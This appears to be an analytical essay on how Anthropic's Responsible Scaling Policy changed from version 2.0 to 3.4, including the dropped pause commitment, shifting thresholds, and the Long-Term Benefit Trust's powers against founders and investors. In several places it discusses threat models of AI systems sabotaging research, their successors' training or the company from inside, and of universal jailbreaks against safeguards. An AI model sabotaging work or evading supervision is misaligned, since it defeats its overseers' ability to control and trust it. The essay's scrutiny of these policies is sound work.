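The most important change in version 2.0 may be in a footnote. In 2023, Anthropic had allowed itself to loosen the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. It had also ruled out justifying a catastrophic risk from its own language models by pointing to the same risk from another company's.

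In version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that it would then be adding only a little to the total risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

GovAI also describes the original clause as narrow and the second as broader. Karnofsky's defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy had always carried such a warning, is true only from October 2024. The 2023 version let the company revise its rules, but its only warning about other developers' conduct concerned something close to a war.

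The new clause added a relative standard to a policy whose standards had been almost entirely absolute. Readers could easily miss it, because Anthropic did not include it in the changelog's list of "most notable changes". Anthropic also dropped its promise to manage its finances for a possible pause, and the changelog did not list that either. The company still promised to prepare internal procedures for a pause, which costs much less than having the money to get through one.

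### Version 2.1 and the missing fourth level

Anthropic's original policy had no rules for distant systems, but the company promised to set rules for the next level of models in advance. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would define the abilities that called for ASL-4 and the tests to detect them.

In version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped this promise. It explained that dangerous abilities don't emerge in groups, so tying them all to numbered levels added needless complexity. For example, a model might become very good at biology long before it could do AI research on its own. Anthropic would instead review its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

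The explanation is sensible, and Anthropic did some of the promised work in the same revision by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic defined this as enabling a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. It expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards.

But it left those safeguards to "a future update" and promised only to specify them before training or releasing a model that reached the threshold. The earlier promise would have required the company to think about the next level while that level was still some way off. Under the new one, the company could write the rules when it already had a strong commercial interest in making them easy to meet.

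Version 2.1 also set a lower security requirement than Anthropic had expected. In October 2024, the company had said that a model able to automate AI research would need at least ASL-3 security, and that it expected to require protection against theft by states. Five months later, it required only ASL-3 security for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, along with a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. It required protection against states only for models that would dramatically speed up progress.

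### Version 2.2 and Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, mainly narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic had previously promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now promised controls only against "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from insiders without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, was a "sophisticated" insider and out of scope.

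ASL-3 no longer required Anthropic to protect the model weights from theft by employees who had access to them, only from theft by those who did not. Anthropic said it would still keep improving its protection against employees with access as it prepared for higher security levels.

The company gave two reasons. First, the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves many people using an unprotected model, and the company thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request) was more likely to lead to this than theft, since few employees could steal the weights. Second, for models that automate research, it was more worried about the AI sabotaging the company from inside than about anyone taking a copy.

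The first reason leaves out how hard a leak would be to undo. A single employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone an unprotected model. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. A jailbreak may well be more likely, but a policy about catastrophes should account for both how likely a failure is and how hard it would be to undo. In 2023, Anthropic had based its ASL-3 security rules on the "significant risk of catastrophe" from a stolen model.

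Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after the change, and made it the first model under ASL-3. The timing looks bad because the company changed the rule just before it would first have applied, when Anthropic had the most to gain from a lower standard. Its controls at the time might have met the earlier wording, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic has not shown how they compared.

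The activation is also the best evidence that the policy worked. In 2023, Anthropic had predicted that the ASL-3 rules would become difficult, binding constraints within a year or two, and they took effect after 20 months. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the need to comply had pushed it to build better classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It also said that it had applied the safeguards even when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which a company that did not take its policy seriously probably would not have done.

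### Broken rules and changed rules

When Anthropic announced version 2.0 of the policy, it published its first review of its own compliance and admitted to breaking some of its own rules. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had been unclear about how and where to record changes to the sample tests in the policy. In some evaluations, it had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved performance, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

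Anthropic said all of these lapses posed minimal risk, which is easy to believe of the late evaluations, since a late test still gives the right answer. The weak testing is more worrying in principle, because a test that doesn't get the model's best work can make a dangerous model look safe. The policy had specifically warned against this. Anthropic replied that its models were still far enough below the thresholds. That was plausible in 2024, but the company was reviewing itself.

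The retreat on ASL-4 is harder to classify. Anthropic dropped the promise less than two months before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. The promise fell due when a model in training triggered the ASL-3 tests, and outsiders don't know whether Claude Opus 4 had done so by the end of March. Anthropic therefore either missed the commitment and then deleted it, or cancelled it shortly before it fell due. It had published new thresholds by then, but these only describe dangerous abilities, and Anthropic had promised the tests as well.

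Anthropic followed its own procedure when it changed the rule to exclude insiders, and it recorded the change openly before releasing the model, so the change was not a violation. Critics still have little reason to be reassured, because a company that can amend a rule a week before it applies will seldom need to break it.

### How much inexperience explains

Anthropic's main reply is that nobody had written such a policy before. It said so from the start, comparing the work to "building the airplane while flying it". It concluded from the first year that the rules needed more flexibility and that it had to get better at tracking whether it followed them.

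Anthropic changed its testing rules partly because it found that a three-month schedule led its teams to test often when they would have done better to improve the tests. It also concluded that the science was too immature to justify a particular safety buffer, which suggests that the earlier sixfold figure was partly a guess. Critics are right that these changes made the policy harder to check from outside, but keeping a buffer without a sound basis would not have made the models safer.

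Experience also gives some support to using judgement instead of fixed pass marks. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either, so a fixed pass mark would have given a clear but possibly wrong answer. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous.

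Inexperience is a weaker excuse for the missing ASL-4 rules. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it couldn't yet define the higher levels, so it promised to define each one in advance. Learning that the work was hard is a reason to start it earlier or ask for help. Inexperience doesn't explain the narrower security rules either, because Anthropic defended them with arguments about who would steal a model and why, which it could have made in 2023.

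The clause about competitors reflects a view about what a careful company owes the world in a race, and inexperience does not explain it. Neither lesson Anthropic drew from its first year concerned rivals, and practice in testing models cannot show that a risk becomes more acceptable when someone else is also taking it. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0, it moved a similar argument from a footnote to the policy's introduction.

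## Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and what critics say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the pause commitment with two lists: precautions Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do, and precautions it thinks every frontier developer should take but that it will not promise to take alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a model in a few situations, but these depend mostly on what its competitors are doing.

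### The two lists

The policy covers four dangerous abilities. This table shows what Anthropic promises and what it recommends for each.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic promises alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
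| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security close to SL4 |
| Sabotage work that people rely on it for, making a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't do this |
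| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment and publish Risk Reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers states, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the AI itself |

SL4 is the second highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined for protecting model weights.

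The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends is widest for the most dangerous models. For known weapons, it expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. For new weapons, it recommends protection against well-funded attackers but promises only to extend its ASL-3 protections, which don't cover state programmes that specifically target the company. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry but doesn't guarantee how safe its models will be.

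Anthropic also stopped using AI Safety Levels to plan for future models because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". It now asks what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. The company concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and it would like third parties to eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

Version 3.0 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to publicly grade its progress and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it.

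Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes an example. In February, the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws, at finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters. It built an automated system, compared the system with the bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The deadline and clear comparison make this goal easier to check than most of the policy. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, and the policy set no penalty for failure.

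The Risk Reports come out every three to six months. They cover every public model, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than the public ones. In each report, Anthropic has to estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also has to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Anthropic therefore still uses the absolute standard to describe risk, but has mostly stopped using it to decide what to do about that risk.

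### When Anthropic would still delay

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of the policy, which describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
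- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good, as far as it can tell.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

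In version 3.0, Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The definition mentions other fields, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model that could help design a new pandemic weapon but could not speed up AI research would therefore not trigger a promised delay.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and needs nine more months to protect it properly. The old and new rules would have these results:

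| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Wait nine months | Wait nine months or until the lead is gone |
| Anthropic is level with rivals who all have strong safeguards | Wait nine months | Wait until its precautions match theirs |
| Anthropic is level with rivals, and at least one has weak safeguards | Wait nine months, unless Anthropic uses the clause about competitors | No promised wait |

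When Anthropic is ahead, the new promise requires it to wait, but waiting shrinks the lead that triggers this requirement. If a rival catches up four months into a nine-month delay, Anthropic no longer has to wait the remaining five. The old clause about competitors also allowed Anthropic to go ahead, but only if the rival was careless.

When Anthropic is level with its rivals, the word "every" means that one rival with poor safeguards releases Anthropic from its promise to match another rival's excellent ones.

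Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Each promise applies only if there is clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic usually has no duty to delay when it is uncertain.

### The argument for the change

In its announcement and in the policy itself, Anthropic makes an argument with five premises:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what many developers do.
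2. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
3. One company may be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models need.
4. Tests give ambiguous results, so a model that seems to reach a danger threshold is weak evidence for persuading other companies and governments to act.
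5. Governments have moved slowly, and the political climate favours competitiveness over safety rules.

Anthropic concludes that it should promise only what it can do alone and campaign for the rest. It says it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

The third premise is true but does little to support the conclusion. A company that can't build a safeguard can still decide on its own not to build the model. The pause commitment was for cases in which the safeguards weren't ready.

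Anthropic's example is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic cites a RAND report that judged SL5, the highest security level, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. But even for models that automate research, Anthropic itself recommends security roughly in line with SL4.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe. Anthropic repeated this warning in June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The claim is plausible for a long pause when less careful rivals are close behind, because they would overtake Anthropic and its influence would probably shrink. It is less convincing for a short pause, because Anthropic could keep studying its existing models and had once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. The company also wrote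 in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic has since delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Nolan (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, the first stage of training moved from November to January. This is evidence that a brief pause need not ruin a leading company, but six weeks is too short to show what a year-long pause would do.

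The premise about ambiguous tests could support the opposite conclusion. If Anthropic can't tell whether a model is dangerous, an absolute standard would require the company to treat it as dangerous. Anthropic says it has done this with its existing safeguards. But it loses less by turning on a safeguard too early than by stopping training because of an ambiguous result.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

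Anthropic had described the old rule as a promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. When the company loosened other rules in October 2024, it said it was keeping this one. Commenters on the forum LessWrong say Anthropic's staff had told them the policy was binding.

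Holden Karnofsky replied on LessWrong that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, but that doesn't settle whether people were entitled to rely on what the company told them. The right to revise it would be little comfort to anyone who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because the company had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic changed the rule before any model triggered a pause, so it did not technically break the rule. It counts this in its favour, saying it chose to acknowledge the problem before reaching the higher safety levels. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, and that time was probably close.

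On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, and said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would not in itself have required a pause.

The next threshold was for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the current version of this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Under version 2.2, such models would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had left largely undefined. The comparison is rough because the company has since reworded the threshold, but it suggests that Anthropic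 withdrew its promise less than a year before it might have had to keep it.

### Waiting for rivals

Critics also object that making safeguards depend on competitors invites a race to the bottom. If two developers each promise to delay once the other has strong safeguards, neither has to act first. Both can then keep their promises without delaying, even though both might prefer that they both delay.

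If both developers were already careful, the same promises would help to keep them careful. Anthropic hopes for this outcome, and says such commitments could prevent an accidental race to the bottom if other developers prioritise safety and show that they do. But a conditional promise is much better at preserving high standards than at creating them. Anthropic does go first with the precautions it promises to take alone, but these no longer include a general promise to delay.

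OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have made similar changes to their own frameworks. This fits the Index reviewer's complaint that Anthropic's retreat undermined such frameworks "across the board", but Version 3.0 can't have started the trend. Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend partly on the rest of the industry in February 2025, and OpenAI added a clause about competitors that April, both before Version 3.0 came out.

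Anthropic's earlier clause, from October 2024, could have encouraged the other companies to take the same position, but they could also have reached it independently because they all faced the same competition. A rival citing Anthropic's policy as a reason for changing its own would be stronger evidence of influence.

Anthropic relies on similar evidence when it takes credit for good changes. In February it said that its first policy had encouraged other companies, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. Timing alone is weak evidence in both cases. But if Anthropic's example can raise its rivals' standards, as its founding argument assumes, critics can reasonably worry about how those rivals will respond when it drops a promise.

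### GovAI's more favourable reading

GovAI's analysis of version 3.0 is more positive. The institute points out that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards and now reports more. The policy's text supports both points. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and the Risk Reports cover some models that the public can't use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than its public ones.

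If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because its competitors pose similar risks, its reports also have to describe how Anthropic's abilities and safeguards compare with theirs, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The old clause about competitors did not require such a detailed comparison.

The favourable reading works best for current models. For future ones, Anthropic lowered the safeguards it had led people to expect. In 2025, it expected a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme to need ASL-4 safeguards. In version 3.0, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the closest equivalent. A company can keep all its existing safeguards and still become less safe if its models improve faster than the safeguards do.

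More reporting makes up for the dropped promise to pause only if someone acts on the reports. If Anthropic announced that one of its models posed a serious risk, customers could leave, employees could resign and legislators could pass a law. These pressures are real, but slower and less certain than a rule that stops training.

### The frontier compliance framework

Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says that the scaling policy may meet some legal requirements, but that it wants to reserve the policy for the risks it considers most important. In the policy, Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats, while SB 53 gives the term a specific legal definition.

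The separation matters because, under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its published framework. A rule in the compliance framework can therefore have legal force that a goal in the Roadmap lacks. Critics complain that the compliance framework makes no binding commitments about how Anthropic uses its models internally.

This would be a serious gap, because two of the four dangers in the scaling policy are likely to appear first inside AI companies. Before any customer uses it, an AI system that writes much of a developer's code might sabotage the training of its successor or speed up research beyond what people can supervise. Anthropic addresses internal use in its Risk Reports and monitoring plans, but those plans are part of the voluntary policy, which Anthropic can change with its board's approval.

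### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by 8 July 2026, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4 as the latest. Several revisions changed the thresholds, which critics already considered too vague.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2 April 2026) clarified what counts as automated AI research. Readers had pointed out that "two years of progress in one" could refer to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant AI progress, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double how fast AI improves. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the rate of progress would mean about an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9). A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and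 engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defined as within a factor of five.

In the same version, Anthropic added that it was free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and described the addition as a clarification. In the current text, it says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in situations that Appendix A does not cover. This may reassure people who trust the company's judgement, but it creates no new duty.

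Version 3.2, from 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it a say in who carries them out.

Version 3.3, from 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new weapons. A model now meets it only if it can "functionally substitute" for rare human experts, so that a well-funded team could do without one of the few hundred best specialists in the world. This is harder to meet than the earlier wording, "significantly help". But Anthropic also lowered the damage required, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse, so it is hard to say whether the revision made the policy stricter overall.

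Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) more clearly raised the threshold for automated research. Suppose AI progress once reached ninefold a year, but would now have slowed to threefold without help from AI. If AI tools keep it at ninefold, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, because two years at threefold also give a ninefold gain. This could have crossed the threshold in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly, which here means 81-fold a year.

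Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and steady progress might continue at the same pace. That makes sense for detecting runaway progress. But AI systems could take over most of the research at a normal pace without crossing the threshold, and this might also make the research much harder to supervise. The policy addresses that danger under a different threshold, which does not trigger the promised delays.

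The revisions also show why a numerical threshold can still be hard to apply. Anthropic can define a doubling precisely, but to measure it, the company has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Reviewers who want quantitative thresholds would also need to agree on how to measure them.

Version 3.4 also reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic had promised to show the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises only that at least 200 employees will see them. It says some information is too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company. That is a good reason, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice when a report omits something important.

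### Who decides whether the conditions apply

Anthropic itself judges when its models have crossed the threshold for automated research, whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals' safeguards are strong. Even an honest company could get these judgements wrong, especially when the correct answer would cost it months of sales.

METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic did not say it had met the threshold until November. Even then, it based its decision on future models and judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the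 threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The November decision matters because Appendix A applies once Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model. Whether Anthropic must now delay depends on how it judges its competitors. Amodei presented the company's recent precautions as voluntary, and Nolan reports that no safety incident prompted the six-week delay. The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it can slow down without a rule. But because Anthropic is not applying a published rule, outsiders have no agreed way to judge whether six weeks is enough.

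Amodei also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is broader than anything in Appendix A because it does not depend on competitors, but it does depend on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but barely argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Anthropic would stop only when its leaders no longer believed AI could be built safely, outsiders need to know what evidence would change the leaders' minds.

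The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final say in most cases, but version 3.0 added a requirement that both the board and the Trust explicitly approve the report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The Trust can therefore veto a decision that relies heavily on the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment, but only if management acknowledges that reliance.

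## How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works and who can overrule it

The Trust approves certain risk reports, but its main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, a majority of the board. This power protects the company well from its investors but less well from its co-founders, who can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees join them.

### A shareholder with no interest in profit

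Stockholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Many companies pay directors partly in shares. When it announced the Trust in September 2023, Anthropic argued that this pushes directors to put stockholders first. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, but gives the public no way to make them do so.

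Anthropic thought this was a bigger problem in AI than in most industries because AI could do so much harm to outsiders. For example, an AI model could help start a pandemic, and people who died in it would have had no contract with Anthropic, unlike customers, who can buy from another company if they dislike the price of Claude.

The company therefore created a stockholder whose job is to consider those people. It issued the Trust a special class of shares, Class T, with the right to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, describes the legal design. The three worked on it as Anthropic's outside counsel.

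The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which means its trustees serve an aim rather than particular people. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, which is to balance profit with the company's stated public purpose. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as someone's grandchildren, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them.

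The Trust was meant to gain power in stages, electing one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Anthropic said it phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure and thought young companies work best with few people in charge.

Anthropic meant the Trust to influence rare decisions, such as whether to test a future model carefully for catastrophic risks or rush to be first to market. It did not expect the Trust to interfere in everyday business. It called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to other companies.

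### The case that the Trust was powerless

Because the design was new, Anthropic included several ways to change it. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, as could the trustees and directors until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would rise over time.

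In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on AI Lab Watch, mainly criticized this failsafe. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have held enough shares to reach it. Stein-Perlman added that stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who expect to lose their authority if they anger investors may avoid angering them.

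Stein-Perlman also argued that the secrecy was itself a bad sign, because publishing the trust agreement would do Anthropic little harm unless the terms were weak. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because strong terms could also be embarrassing. As one commenter pointed out, investors who had just watched OpenAI's board fire its chief executive might not have liked to read that Anthropic's trustees could cause similar chaos.

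Other commenters objected to the word "powerless". One would use it only if a simple majority of stockholders could override the Trust, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another thought readers should assign at least a 10% chance to the Trust being powerless in some sense. They mostly disagreed about the word, and the point about threats holds either way, since a trustee can have legal powers and still be afraid to use them.

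Critics also worried that the company, and groups of large long-term stockholders, could "enforce" the trust. A commenter offered an innocent explanation: a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, so someone else must be able to. That makes sense, but Anthropic gave this power to itself and its stockholders, and both are more likely to sue trustees for being too strict than for being too lenient.

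### What the certificates showed

Stein-Perlman then obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which sets out its share classes and voting rules, from the state of Delaware. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights with 75% of the general votes until November 2025, and would need 85% after that.

They could also do it through separate votes by the founders, the investors from the first funding round and the later investors with voting shares. A majority of each group was enough until November 2025. The requirement then rose to 75% for the founders and the later investors.

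Three-quarters of the board, or four directors on a board of five, also had to agree to any such change in the certificate. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to vote to weaken it. This was much better protection than critics had feared, but it did not necessarily cover the trust agreement, a separate document that was still secret.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, published on LessWrong on 7 October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined a newer certificate. It had no rule that let other shareholders override the Trust, and no one could convert the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares without the Trust's consent. The writer concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement.

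Anthropic made the agreement public 19 days later. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the trust and founder agreements were among the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's share filing. Stein-Perlman had asked for the trust agreement almost two and a half years earlier. Publication answers the complaint about secrecy, but by then Anthropic had long been citing the Trust as a reason for confidence in the company.

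### Slow appointments

The Trust's right to elect directors has little effect while the seats are empty. The Trust was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. By then, two of the five original trustees had left. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, left in December 2023, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano left in April 2024.

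The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024. In February 2026, it had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April. He joined the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Kreps. Kreps resigned in May, so these four directors served together for less than two months.

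The seat was still empty on 7 October. The board had three directors from the Trust's side and three elected by investors: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months Dario Amodei could have decided any vote that split the board between the two groups.

The Trust had lost its majority because the trustees had not filled the seat, not because any investor had taken the majority away. They may have had trouble finding someone suitable, since many people with relevant experience work for Anthropic's customers, suppliers or rivals. The LessWrong writer presumed that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. Even so, a body whose main power is appointing directors should treat a vacancy that leaves it without control as urgent.

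### The five classes of stock

Anthropic's listing left the Trust's rights in place but gave the founders a new power. The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees, excluding the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
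| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

Shareholders use the general vote to decide most questions put to them and to elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders win any general vote if they vote together, no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues.

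The founders' voting power is far greater than their financial stake. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each held about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing. Together, they held roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would not affect their control of the Class F share. Two irrevocable agreements also let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

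A majority of the founders still in the group decides how to vote the Class F share. The group currently has seven founders, so four people can direct more than half of the general vote. If only three founders remained, two could do so. When the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the outcome.

The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. The Trust's power should therefore grow relative to the founders' as they leave, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the Trust to run the company once enough of them have gone. But the founders could stay for decades, and Anthropic expects the most dangerous models to arrive much sooner.

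Stein-Perlman's worry about Amazon and Google now looks much less serious, because their shares carry no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that their stakes after the offering were 14.6% and 13.4%. Google and several other suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing. These could give them another way to apply pressure, though Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that they have used them.

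In June, before Anthropic disclosed these terms, Gioino's Fortune article *Harvard Law* (2026) reported the view that Anthropic was about to sell a safety mission that "Wall Street can veto". The final structure largely answers that objection. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from several rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Public investors cannot outvote the controlling holder or group, so the more important question is who can outvote the Trust.

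### How founders and employees can overrule the Trust

The founders can't overrule the Trust alone, because the Class F share gives them no say over the four directors whom the Trust elects. This is why the employees' Class E shares matter. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described those shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees".

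The rule is a real check because Anthropic doesn't issue Class E shares to the co-founders, so they can't supply the employees' consent themselves. Many employees joined because they worry about AI, and some have publicly disagreed with Anthropic's leaders, including the six who signed the call for a ban on superintelligence.

But employees are poorly placed to judge neutrally. Their managers ultimately report to the founders, who decide whom to hire and promote. Many employees also own shares whose price would fall if the Trust blocked an important product. Rijo found that an employee who joins a competitor loses the Class E stock too. This sensibly keeps rivals out of Anthropic's votes, but it also takes the vote away from people who leave in protest and join another AI developer.

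The strength of this check depends on how many employees have to agree. The founders could probably win a bare majority by arguing that the company's survival is at stake, but a worried minority could protect the Trust if a large supermajority were required.

In 2024, under the certificate that Stein-Perlman found, investors' votes were central to any attempt to weaken the Trust. The route that Mowshowitz describes depends instead on people who work at Anthropic. They probably care more about the company's mission than the average investor does, but they also run the projects that the Trust might want to stop.

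### A blocked release

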